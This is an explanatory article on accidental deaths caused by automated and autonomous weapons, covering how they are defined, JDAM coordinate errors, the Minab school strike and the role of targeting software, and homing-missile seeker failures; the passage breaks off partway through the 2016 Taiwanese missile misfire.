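# Accidental deaths from malfunctions in automated and autonomous weapons

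## What counts as an accidental death caused by an automated weapon?

On 24 September 2026 a small explosive drone crashed inside an Israeli army post in northern Gaza while its crew was launching it. Two reservists, Nadav Kali and Ofek Moalem, picked it up minutes later, and it exploded and killed them. The Times of Israel's *Two reservists killed in IDF drone explosion accident during operations in Gaza* attributes this account to the army's preliminary inquiry.

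A death counts as accidental here if a partly automatic weapon kills someone whom nobody on its own side meant to kill. Such weapons include bombs that steer to a set of coordinates, missiles that search for a ship or an aircraft, air defence batteries that can fire by themselves, and armed drones. The dead may be enemy civilians, passers-by or the weapon's own crew. When they are soldiers of the same side or of an ally, armed forces call it fratricide, or friendly fire. Most of the recorded deaths involve machines that follow fixed rules engineers wrote in advance, and few involve the machine learning behind today's artificial intelligence. In some cases the machine worked as designed, but in a situation its designers had not foreseen.

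### Who picks the target

Armed forces classify these weapons by how much the machine decides. The usual scale comes from U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (current version, 2023). In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) call the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon the most commonly cited one. A weapon's classification helps determine whether it needs senior approval before development.

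A weapon's place on the scale depends on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon, once launched, engages (uses force against) only targets or target groups that a person has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a person. In supervised mode, an autonomous weapon still engages by itself, but an operator watches and can stop it. If the operator does nothing, a weapon in supervised mode fires, while a semi-autonomous weapon does not because it has no target.

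The Joint Direct Attack Munition, or JDAM, is at the bottom of the scale. It is a tail kit that steers an ordinary bomb to given coordinates using satellite navigation and inertial navigation (motion sensors that track the bomb's own movement). The standard kit has no camera and cannot recognise what is at those coordinates, so it would steer a bomb to a hospital as accurately as to a bunker. Because a person chooses the spot, the JDAM fits the wording for semi-autonomous weapons. Even that label may overstate its autonomy, because the directive's scope clause refers to guided munitions "capable of automated target selection", and a JDAM does not select targets.

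A homing missile finds and follows its target with a seeker, which consists of a sensor and software. The seeker may lock on before launch or only after the missile has reached the target area. The directive classes both kinds of missile as semi-autonomous, but for the lock-on-after-launch kind, the crew's tactics and procedures must make it likely that the only targets in the seeker's "acquisition basket", the stretch of sea or sky it can search at that moment, are the ones the operator selected. Nothing in the missile enforces this. If a crew fires it into a busy shipping lane, the seeker in effect determines which ship is hit, yet the missile is still formally classed as semi-autonomous.

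A battery of Patriot, the American ground-based air defence system, consists of a radar, a crewed control station and missile launchers. In one mode, the operator has to order each launch. In the other, called supervised mode, the computer launches at whatever it has classified as a threat unless the operator stops it. Changing the mode therefore changes the weapon's class, so an account of a Patriot accident is incomplete unless it states which mode the battery was in.

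A person may make every decision about targets and force for a remotely piloted drone, as Anews points out in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The drone in Gaza was of this kind, a "first-person view" model that a pilot steers using its camera feed. Such a drone may still have an autopilot that holds it level or flies it home after a lost link (the loss of the radio connection with its operator). This autonomy in flying can also kill people, but it does not make the drone an autonomous weapon.

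Loitering munitions, armed drones that wait over an area and destroy themselves when they strike a target, can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how their targets are chosen. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, does not class them as autonomous if they wait for the right moment to hit a pre-selected target. The directive makes the same distinction in more detail, and says an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific target group", but not a model of tank. A munition that waits for one radar truck marked by an operator is therefore semi-autonomous, but the same munition is autonomous if it is sent to hit any radar of that model.

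The US military may soon move from semi-autonomous to supervised systems, in the terms above. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" in the targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026, whereas a person initiates them today. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing current systems rather than future ones.

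### Fixed rules and learned ones

How a machine makes decisions is separate from how much it decides. In rule-based automation, engineers write the conditions for each decision. An air defence program might class an object as an incoming missile if it flies faster than a set speed, descends more steeply than a set angle and does not answer IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query to which friendly aircraft reply. After an accident, an investigator can read the rule, run the recorded radar data through it and see which condition determined the result.

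In machine learning, engineers collect thousands of pictures with labels such as "tank" or "lorry", and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a program until its answers match the labels. The program can fail when a scene differs from the training pictures in a way nobody thought to test. Because it contains no written rule for identifying a tank, investigators have no rule to check. Programs that use written rules also fail in unforeseen situations, but their faults are usually easier to find.

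Weapons at any level of autonomy can use either hand-written rules or learned software. A decades-old battery that runs on hand-written rules is autonomous if it fires by itself. A modern drone with a learned image recogniser is semi-autonomous if the software only suggests targets to a pilot. When the Pentagon issued the 2023 directive, an official said that not all autonomous weapons would use AI (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

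The word "AI" has no settled meaning either. Hepworth and colleagues compare several definitions and adopt "the automation of cognition", while the Australian Army counts any technique that automates functions typically associated with human intelligence. Under the Army's definition, a 1980s air defence program that distinguishes aircraft from missiles could count as AI. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* found that a 2021 Pentagon memo applied ethical principles to "AI-enabled autonomous systems", a term that no policy defined. A report that "AI" killed someone therefore conveys little unless it specifies which function the software performed and by what technique.

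### Failure, malfunction and intent

The directive's glossary defines failure broadly, as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality" or an inability to perform as intended or designed. Its list of possible causes includes human error, faulty interaction between person and machine, malfunctions, degraded communications, software coding errors and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. It also includes enemy actions such as cyber-attacks, tampering with the supply chain, jamming (drowning a radio signal in noise), spoofing (sending a receiver a false signal) and decoys. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a ban on such weapons, noted that the list repeats the one in the 2012 version and took it as an official admission of the risks. The list does admit the risks, but it doesn't show how often any of these causes occurs.

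A failure in this sense does not require a fault in the machine. "Malfunction" is much narrower and means that hardware or software departed from its designed behaviour. If a clerk types the wrong grid reference and the bomb flies to it as designed, human error has caused a failure, but the bomb has not malfunctioned.

The directive's other key term is "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. It includes damage to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Nearby civilians' deaths that a commander foresees and lawfully accepts when ordering a strike are neither unintended engagements nor accidents in any ordinary sense. A weapon can also fail without an unintended engagement, as when a missile drops into the sea. The Gaza drone failed too, but "engagement"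 is an odd word for an explosion in the hands of the drone's own crew.

The glossary also defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as seeking the lowest possible risk by never firing. Any weapon that people use will carry some risk of this kind, so the candour is welcome. But the definition gives no number for "acceptable", so an outsider cannot tell from the text whether a given accident rate would meet the standard.

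Deliberate attacks do not count as accidents, but it can be hard to decide which attacks were deliberate. Suppose a commander bombs a house because an informant wrongly said that fighters were inside. The bomb hit its intended target and the mistake was entirely human, so automation played no part in the deaths. Now suppose a console labels an airliner as a fighter jet, and the crew believes it and shoots the airliner down. The crew meant to fire, but not at an airliner. Those deaths count as accidents because a machine's error led to the attack.

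### Five causes

The directive's list is long and its entries overlap. Five causes cover the same ground:

- A part or a program breaks. A fin jams, a battery dies, or a coding error makes the software depart from its design.
- The design works as specified, but the specification is wrong. A rule treats every steep, fast descent as a missile, and a friendly pilot descends steeply and fast.
- The input is wrong. Someone enters bad coordinates, or the machine works from an old map.
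- The operator misunderstands the machine, for instance by taking it to be waiting for an order when it is about to fire.
- An enemy interferes, by jamming, spoofing, decoys or a cyber-attack.

These describe what went wrong, not who was to blame, because a wrong input may result from a clerk's carelessness or from a keypad design that makes mistakes easy.

A single death can also have more than one cause. For example, an armed, uncrewed patrol boat might guard a harbour and fire on any vessel that crosses a line on its electronic chart. If the port moves the line but nobody loads the new chart, the boat could kill a fisherman who respects the new line but crosses the old one. The input is wrong because the chart is out of date, and the specification is wrong because the designers let the boat fire without checking the chart's date. An inquiry that looks only at the chart will lead to retraining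 for the people who load charts, and the boat will be changed only if the inquiry also examines its design. The death belongs under both causes, so a tally by cause can exceed the number of dead.

The cause of the Gaza deaths was similarly unclear in the first days. JNS's *Two IDF reservists killed in Gaza drone explosion* reports that the drone turned back towards the troops before it crashed, rather than failing at take-off. Investigators were considering both a technical malfunction and electronic interference by Hamas, although the army doubted that Hamas had the means. The crash and the later detonation may also have had different causes. Israel National News' *They tried to move it to safety* (2026) added that the men had switched off the drone's remote control and were moving the drone away from other soldiers. If they thought switching off the control had made the warhead safe, misunderstanding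 is another possible cause, but what they believed is unknown.

### Why the definitions are in dispute

Governments have a stake in how autonomous weapons are defined, because the definition decides what a future treaty would restrict. Britain is the clearest example. Its 2017 military doctrine reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that the wording seems designed to make that declaration possible. Britain has since softened the definition. Under the 2017 wording, autonomous weapons have almost certainly killed no one by accident, because no weapon with such understanding was in service.

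In 2022, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard also proposed a demanding definition, under which an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that a weapon that rewrites itself in the field could not pass the tests the law requires, so the definition would outlaw all autonomous weapons in advance. But the definition requires less than they assume. Any guidance computer constantly changes its internal states, and Taddeo and Blanchard make a weapon's ability to change its own rules optional.

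Lundgren and Wood would also add the words "if properly functioning" to the American definition, which covers a weapon that "can select and engage targets". They argue that, read strictly, the definition excludes a weapon whose target selection has broken down, just as it becomes dangerous. Few officials would read the directive so literally, since much of it concerns failures of autonomous weapons, but in a treaty the extra words would close a loophole with little drawback.

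Treaty talks have been running for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2025, the chair's draft covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target. Delegates argued at length because some wanted to add "identify" before "select", as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records. By December, "identify" was in the draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). If a weapon must do all three things to qualify, the definition might not cover one that fires by itself at targets another system has identified.

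The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a United Nations meeting. As Lundgren and Wood quote it, the agreed wording covers systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". They find this too broad because it could include a system built only to shoot down missiles, whose debris may fall on a town. The breadth is useful for studying accidents, because a definition limited to weapons aimed at people would leave out people hit by falling debris. The International Committee of the Red Cross had urged states not to narrow the draft, calling the characterisation "workable and principled" (ICRC 2026). In November a review conference extended the experts' work through 2027 and 2028 without deciding whether the result will be binding, Anews reported.

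The American wording may also change. A June 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

Until the terms settle, a count of accidental deaths depends heavily on the definition used. A count restricted to autonomous weapons in the directive's sense would include a friendly pilot shot down by a battery in supervised mode. It would exclude the same pilot if an operator had ordered the launch on the computer's advice, along with everyone killed by a JDAM given wrong coordinates and the two men in Gaza. A count of all automated weapons would include all of these cases. Lundgren and Wood observe that the broad definition covers even landmines, since a mine engages whoever steps on it with no further action by a person. The directive excludes mines by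 name, which is reasonable because mine victims would far outnumber all the others in any count that included them.

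## How can a satellite-guided bomb kill the wrong people?

A JDAM steers towards the coordinates people load into it. In the best-documented JDAM accidents, the bomb worked but the coordinates were wrong. The tail kit can also break, and an enemy can jam its satellite receiver. But a working bomb that loses the satellite signal should usually still land within tens of metres of its aim point, while wrong coordinates can send it a kilometre or more from the intended target.

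### Measuring the target

Someone must work out the target's coordinates before the bomb is dropped. Planners may take them from a map or satellite image days in advance, or a controller on the ground may calculate them minutes before the attack by adding the distance and direction of the target to their own GPS position. Either way, the coordinates will be slightly off, and the distance between them and the target's true position is called the target location error. Better steering cannot reduce this error. If the bomb's own scatter is about 5 metres, the target location error is about 20 metres, and the two are independent, the combined error is √(5² + 20²), or about 21 metres. Perfect steering would reduce that only to about 20 metres.

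Writing the coordinates down can introduce much larger errors, because there is more than one format. A degree of latitude has 60 minutes and a minute has 60 seconds, but some devices show decimal fractions of a minute instead of seconds. If a target is at 30.50 minutes, which equals 30 minutes 30 seconds, someone who mistakes the last two digits for seconds will enter 30 minutes 50 seconds. One second of latitude covers about 31 metres on the ground, so this 20-second error moves the aim point by about 620 metres. Software can reject an entry of 75 seconds, but it cannot easily catch this mistake because 50 is a valid number of seconds.

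Swapping two digits in a target's coordinates can make a bomb land a mile away. In the early hours of 13 October 2001, in the first week of the American air campaign in Afghanistan, a Navy F/A-18 fighter dropped a 2,000-pound JDAM meant for a military helicopter at Kabul airport. It landed in a residential area about a mile from the target. The US Department of Defense's *JDAM Misses Intended Target in Afghanistan* (2001) cited reports of four deaths and eight injuries, which the department could not confirm, and attributed the miss to an error in the targeting process. In the Los Angeles Times' *Errant Bomb Hits Housing Row in Kabul* (2001), defence officials said that military personnel had apparently transposed figures in the target's latitude and longitude, and that neither the bomb nor the aircraft had failed. The officials did not give the figures, but changing 33.4 minutes of latitude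 to 34.3, for example, moves the aim point by 0.9 minutes, or about 1,670 metres, which is slightly over a mile.

The same kind of mistake can happen with unguided bombs. On 6 March 2025, two South Korean KF-16 fighters on an exercise dropped eight of them on Pocheon, a town near a firing range, injuring 43 people, 14 of them soldiers, but killing no one. An airman had mistyped the coordinates. The air force required three checks: one when loading the coordinates into the jet, one in flight, and a visual check of the target before release. Its interim investigation found that the airman had skipped the first check, allegedly after a printer fault, and that a pilot had reported seeing the target when he could not have seen it. A crew can drop a JDAM through cloud from high altitude, which is its main advantage, but they then cannot check the target by sight before release.

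A JDAM also needs the target's height, because it steers for a point in three dimensions and usually comes down at a slant. If the height entered is too high, the bomb passes through the point in mid-air and lands beyond the target, and if it is too low, the bomb lands short. The horizontal miss is roughly the height error divided by the tangent of the angle of descent, so a 100-metre height error causes a miss of about 58 metres at a 60-degree dive and 100 metres at 45 degrees. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2001) listed a wrong height for a mountain target among the possible causes of the strike near Kandahar in December 2001.

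### Loading and release

The coordinates then have to reach the aircraft and the bomb. Ground crew can load them before take-off, the aircrew can type them in during flight, or a targeting pod can supply them by datalink. A controller who calls for a strike may read them out over the radio or send them by computer. The Associated Press' *Deadly accident shows 'smart bomb' isn't perfect* noted that a listener can misunderstand a voice message and an operator can mistype a number. A spokesman for Boeing, which makes the kit, told the agency that the bomb is only "as accurate as the coordinates it's given".

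Before release, the aircraft also gives the bomb its starting position and velocity, a step that engineers call transfer alignment. The bomb needs them because inertial navigation works by adding up small measured movements. It can calculate how far the bomb has travelled since the start, but not where the start was. Any error at the start therefore stays, and some errors grow. After *t* seconds the total is roughly

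e₀ + v₀t + ½bt²

where e₀ is the initial error in position, v₀ the initial error in velocity and b a constant fault in the sensors that measure acceleration. A velocity error of 0.2 metres per second, slower than a crawling baby, adds up to 20 metres over a fall of 100 seconds. While the bomb receives satellite signals, it keeps correcting these errors, so poor alignment matters most when it receives none.

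### The fall

After release, movable fins on the tail steer the bomb to the aim point. Manufacturers and air forces usually give accuracy as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point that contains half the hits. According to the Associated Press, the CEP in tests in 1998 and 1999 was 9.6 metres. Later published figures for the JDAM are 5 metres or less in its most accurate mode with satellite signals, and 30 metres or less without them for flights of up to 100 seconds.

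The CEP can also be used to estimate roughly how likely a large miss is. If the misses follow a normal bell curve in both directions, the chance of landing more than *r* metres from the aim point is ½ raised to the power (r/CEP)². With a CEP of 30 metres, a bomb would miss by more than 100 metres about once in 2,200 drops. A miss of a mile is too unlikely under this formula to be ordinary scatter, so either something broke or the bomb was heading for the wrong point.

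A bomb that loses its satellite signal for the last few seconds of its fall should miss by metres rather than kilometres, because the inertial half of its guidance kit should keep steering it. StrategyPage suggested that a bomb falling into a deep valley could lose the signal and stop correcting its course, but such a brief loss probably would not explain a huge miss.

Jamming can last for the whole flight, and it has become a serious problem in Ukraine. Satellite signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and arrive very weak, so a modest transmitter near the target can drown them out. News reports in May 2023 said that Russian jamming had made some JDAMs miss, and cited a leaked Pentagon document that described them as particularly susceptible. The kit can use encrypted military signals and reject others, which makes spoofing much harder. An electronic-warfare expert explained in a June 2023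 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, that encryption helps less against jamming because a strong enough jammer can stop the receiver from picking up the signal at all.

Ukraine's JDAMs have wings and can glide for several minutes, so the 100-second figure understates their likely error. If the flight lasts three times as long, an error from velocity triples and one from the acceleration sensors grows ninefold. A 30-metre error could therefore become 90 to 270 metres, enough to hit a different building in a town. However, the reports describe missed targets but don't identify victims, and an outsider examining a crater would struggle to tell whether the bomb was jammed or had slightly wrong coordinates.

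Mechanical failure can produce much larger misses. If a fin jams or bends, the bomb may be unable to follow the course its computer has correctly calculated. StrategyPage reported that jammed fins and wrong coordinates were among the explanations being discussed for the strike near Kandahar. More than 95% of the roughly 450 JDAMs in the original test programme worked, but at that rate there could still be a fair number of failures in a large air campaign.

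Russia has fitted many old bombs with a comparable kit that has folding wings and satellite guidance. Its aircraft often release these glide bombs tens of kilometres from the target, sometimes while still over Russia. If the wings fail to open, the bomb falls far short and may hit a Russian town. In the best-known Russian accident, on 20 April 2023, a munition from a Russian Su-34 bomber exploded in the city of Belgorod, near the Ukrainian border, and injured at least two people. The defence ministry acknowledged an abnormal release from the aircraft but did not identify the weapon, so the fault may have been in the release mechanism rather than a guidance kit.

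### Two strikes on friendly troops

The deadliest of the three known JDAM accidents of autumn 2001 happened on 5 December at a village about ten miles from Kandahar, the last Taliban stronghold in Afghanistan. American special forces were escorting Hamid Karzai, whose appointment as the country's interim leader became public that day. They had taken the village after two days of fighting and were using its clinic as a headquarters. Some Taliban fighters remained on the ridges across the river.

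Lieutenant Colonel David Fox, the battalion commander there, told Frontline in *friendly fire* that his men had noticed a cave entrance 2.5 to 3 kilometres to the south. Fighter jets attacked it with two laser-guided bombs, which seemed to do little damage. The Air Force controllers with Fox then turned to a B-52 bomber overhead carrying 2,000-pound JDAMs.

The following account comes mainly from unnamed defence officials in the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*. One of the controllers worked out the enemy's position with a GPS receiver, but its batteries then needed changing. The receiver automatically displayed its own location after a battery change, and the controller did not re-enter the target's coordinates. He radioed the displayed coordinates to the B-52, and the bomb flew to them. Time gives the same cause but says that the receiver itself began transmitting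 the position to the bomber. The difference matters because a controller reading the coordinates aloud would have had a chance to notice the mistake.

He may have had little chance of noticing the error. Two kilometres is about 1.1 minutes of latitude, so if the cave lay due south, its coordinates would have had the same degrees as his own position and differed by only about one minute. Both sets of numbers would have looked plausible to someone who had been working in that valley for a day. The receiver did not malfunction. It showed its own position at start-up, which is sensible for a navigation aid but dangerous when people also use the device to aim bombs. In terms of the causes in the previous section, the input was wrong, the operator misunderstood the machine, and the design made the misunderstanding easy.

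The bomb arrived at about 9.30 in the morning and landed at the feet of a group of Karzai's fighters, about 30 metres from the clinic. It killed two American soldiers, Jefferson Donald Davis and Daniel Henry Petithory, almost instantly, and a third, Brian Cody Prosser, died of his wounds. Flying glass cut Karzai's face in the schoolhouse next door. Fox told Frontline that the bomb had fallen about two kilometres "short", but if the officials were right about the receiver, it hit its aim point.

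The number of Afghan dead is less certain. According to the *Defense Department Report, December 5*, the Pentagon first announced five deaths and said the bomb had exploded about 100 metres from the troops, which made it sound like a near miss. It raised the figure to six within hours. The Los Angeles Times later reported about 25, citing one of Karzai's bodyguards and Karzai's brother, and a spokesman for US Central Command, which ran the war, said he had no reason to challenge their accounts. Frontline gave at least 23, while Captain Jason Amerine, who led the first special forces team, had heard that about 27 died. The higher figures are more credible because they come from people who knew the men. There was no official count of the Afghan dead, and the explosion left many bodies unidentifiable.

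It is unclear whether the armed forces later changed the receiver or the procedure. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the campaign, told Frontline that the investigation was unfinished and that he still thought someone might have entered bad coordinates in the aircraft. A receiver that started up with a blank target field would have been a simple fix. The bomber's crew could also have asked for the controller's position and compared it with the aim point.

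Another JDAM had gone astray ten days earlier, on 25 November. American troops called in an air strike during a revolt by Taliban prisoners near Mazar-e Sharif, in the north, and the bomb fell close to them. It injured five of them, none life-threateningly, Rhem (2001) reported in *Five Service Members Injured in 'Friendly Fire' Incident* for the Pentagon's news service. The military was still investigating the cause in December, according to the Associated Press.

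### The wrong building

Sometimes the bomb works and everyone copies the coordinates correctly, but the planners have misidentified the building there. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American JDAMs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency nearby. The Los Angeles Times attributed the error to an outdated map. China did not accept that the attack was a mistake, and if China was right, these deaths were not accidental. On the American account, better guidance would not have saved anyone, because the bombs hit the building the planners had chosen.

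A similar error appears to have killed far more people in Minab, a town in southern Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck an elementary school there. A Tomahawk, like a JDAM, flies to a place that people chose beforehand rather than searching for a target itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Drop Site News, an investigative outlet, found at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) reports that 168 students and 14 teachers died.

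The Pentagon has not published its findings. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March and promised to share the truth "when we have it", according to Fox News's *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). By October, officials described the report as nearly complete, but Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The causes were still not public on 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

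A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The finding is still compatible with an accident in the sense used here, because an attacker can be grossly careless about what a building is without meaning to kill the children inside.

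Most public information about the cause comes from anonymous sources. According to a New York Times account of the preliminary inquiry, relayed by ARY News, Central Command derived the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Los Angeles Times reported in September that the United States had yet to accept responsibility publicly, so ARY News goes too far in stating that the Pentagon had done so. But according to WBOI, NPR confirmed that a preliminary internal investigation had found the United States responsible.

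Officials directly involved in the investigation gave the Los Angeles Times a fuller account. The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that the two were separated by walls and had separate entrances by 2017, and that the school had brightly painted walls and a football pitch in 2018. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so the site kept its old military label. In 2026, planners were preparing to hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon units that worked to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site.

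The officials also blamed overreliance on AI. Staff had entered the site, with the wrong label, into Maven Smart System, a program from the company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps commanders plan attacks. The site was then among the targets recommended for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Some staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the matter.

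No published official finding establishes that AI contributed to the deaths. The claim that it did depends on the anonymous officials, who were in a position to know. But people inside the armed forces have a reason to share the blame with a contractor, just as Palantir has a reason to reject it. The Hindustan Times and The Straits Times both credit the account to Bloomberg, so their articles are not independent evidence.

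The officials describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In their account, people assumed that software had made a check for them. Even if the officials are right, the program did not mistake a school for a base, since the label was wrong years before anyone entered it into Maven. If the old label explains everything, Minab was an intelligence failure like Belgrade, and automation only delivered the missiles. But the software was part of the cause if Maven's speed, or misplaced trust in it, kept someone from opening a recent satellite image.

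More automation might also have helped. NDTV reported that some targeting experts hope software will automatically compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps, so that a person can recheck anything odd. This could have flagged the school in Minab, which operated openly, if it appeared in those sources.

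## How can a homing weapon pick the wrong target?

A homing missile flies to an object that its seeker has selected, whereas a JDAM flies to a point that people have given it. A crew firing a homing missile can therefore hit something they did not know was there. In the three fatal cases below, people also made serious mistakes, so each case requires explaining both why the missile was flying towards that area and why its seeker selected that object.

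### How a seeker selects an object

Many homing missiles use radar. An active seeker carries its own transmitter and detects the echoes. A semi-active seeker has only a receiver, so a radar on the ground or on a ship has to illuminate the target for it.

An anti-ship missile usually flies most of the way on inertial navigation and switches on its radar near the target's expected position. At 300 metres per second, the missile takes about five and a half minutes to cover 100 kilometres, and a ship doing 15 metres per second (about 30 knots) can travel 5 kilometres in that time. If nobody knows the ship's course, the seeker has to search an area about 10 kilometres across. A smaller search area would contain fewer bystanders, but the ship would often be outside it.

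Waves reflect radar too, so the software ignores every echo weaker than a set threshold. If the threshold is too high, the missile flies past real ships, and if it is too low, the missile may chase waves. The threshold is a poor way to tell a frigate from a fishing boat because an echo's strength depends so heavily on distance. The received power is proportional to

σ/R⁴

where σ is the object's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar, and R is its distance. Halving the distance makes the echo 16 times stronger. A boat with a sixteenth of a frigate's cross-section therefore returns as strong an echo from 10 kilometres as the frigate does from 20. Software can correct for distance, but the cross-section also changes a great deal with the angle of view.

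When several objects exceed the threshold, the software needs a rule for choosing among them. It might choose the object with the strongest echo, which could be a tanker rather than the small warship next to it, or the object closest to the predicted position, which works only if the prediction was accurate. The seeker then locks on to the chosen object, tracking it inside a small window called a gate and ignoring echoes from outside.

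The crew can check which object the seeker has selected if it locks on before launch, but a seeker that locks on after launch may select its target far beyond the horizon with nobody watching. The War Zone's *Fishing Boat Hit by Accidentally Fired Taiwanese Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile* notes that many anti-ship missiles have long locked on after launch, and that advanced models add infrared cameras, image matching and data links to distinguish between the ships they find.

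A missile can also lose its lock if another missile destroys the target first or the target releases decoys, leaving the gate empty. Designers decide in advance whether the missile will then destroy itself, fly straight on or search again. Searching again makes sense in battle because a target that disappears for a second often comes back, but the missile may instead lock on to a different object above the threshold. During the Falklands War in 1982, Argentine Exocet missiles aimed at British warships apparently flew through a cloud of chaff (metal strips that imitate a ship's echo) and then hit the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor*, killing 12 people.

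### Siberia Airlines Flight 1812

On 4 October 2001 a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk exploded at 36,000 feet over the Black Sea, killing all 78 people on board. Ukrainian and Russian forces were holding an air defence exercise that day at Cape Opuk in Crimea. The Interstate Aviation Committee, a Moscow-based body that investigates air accidents in several former Soviet states, concluded that a Ukrainian S-200 missile had hit the airliner by accident.

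The most detailed account of the missile's flight comes from early assessments by American military officials. In their version, crews fired an S-200 and an S-300, another Soviet-designed missile, at the same target drone. The S-300 destroyed the drone. The S-200 overshot, failed to self-destruct, locked on to the airliner about 250 kilometres further away and exploded about 15 metres above it.

The S-200 has a semi-active seeker, which makes this sequence plausible. The radar beam continues past its target, so with the drone gone, an airliner further along the beam could have returned the strongest remaining echo. A simple continuous beam measures an object's speed but not its distance, so the missile might not have detected the change of target. If it was built to destroy itself on losing its target, the new echo could have prevented that. This explanation is inferred from how such seekers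 work, and the missile's own signals might have contradicted it.

The launch was deliberate, and the drone was a legitimate target. The human error was to fire such a long-range missile towards airspace that airliners were using. Firing two missiles at one drone also made it likely that one would arrive after the other had destroyed the drone. Nobody selected the airliner as a target, and if the American account is right, the missile's seeker locked onto it automatically.

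Both governments at first denied that a missile was responsible. Vladimir Putin said the day after the crash that the weapons in the exercise could not have reached the airliner's route, and Ukrainian officials said that their S-200 had self-destructed. Some Ukrainian officials later admitted that their forces had probably shot down the airliner and suggested that interference from the water had sent the missile off course. Ukraine paid the families $200,000 for each victim but accepted no legal responsibility. When relatives sued, its defence ministry argued that the debris, the radar data and the missile's capabilities ruled out a Ukrainian missile. A Kyiv appeals court dismissed the suit in 2007.

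The ministry also argued, not very convincingly, that the missile's IFF would have prevented it from striking a Soviet-made airliner. Crews normally use IFF from the ground before they fire, and a check on the drone would not have protected an airliner that the seeker found later. The committee's conclusion is more credible because it contradicted the first statements of both governments. The claim that an S-200 hit the airliner is therefore well supported, but how the seeker locked on to it is less certain.

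### The fishing boat off Penghu

The missile that killed a Taiwanese fisherman on 1 July 2016 had no real target. The patrol ship *Chin Chiang* was in harbour at Zuoying in southern Taiwan, where its crew were waiting for examiners to board for a readiness test. The ship carried four Hsiung Feng III supersonic anti-ship missiles. The crew had connected training simulators to missiles 1 and 2, which prevented those two from launching, but missiles 3 and 4 had no such protection.

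A missile of this type cannot fire until someone attaches a connector called a fire plug. Safety rules posted at the control console forbade attaching plugs during tests unless the crew meant to fire. The fullest account of how the crew broke these rules comes from the Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates officials. Chief Petty Officer Chen Ming-hsiu believed that a ship could prove its readiness only with live missiles connected, and examiners had let the ship connect them in previous years. He had a crewman attach four plugs. When the console's display failed, the crewman removed the plugs and left them in the radar room. Petty Officer Kao Chia-chun found them and reattached all four.

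After the repair, Chen tested the circuits with the console in combat mode. He then told Kao to enter two simulated targets and left the room for five to seven minutes. Kao, who had slept for about four hours, decided to practise the launch procedure alone. He had selected a mode in which two missiles arrive together, and the system automatically assigned missiles 1 and 3. The simulator stopped missile 1, but missile 3 launched at 8.15 a.m.

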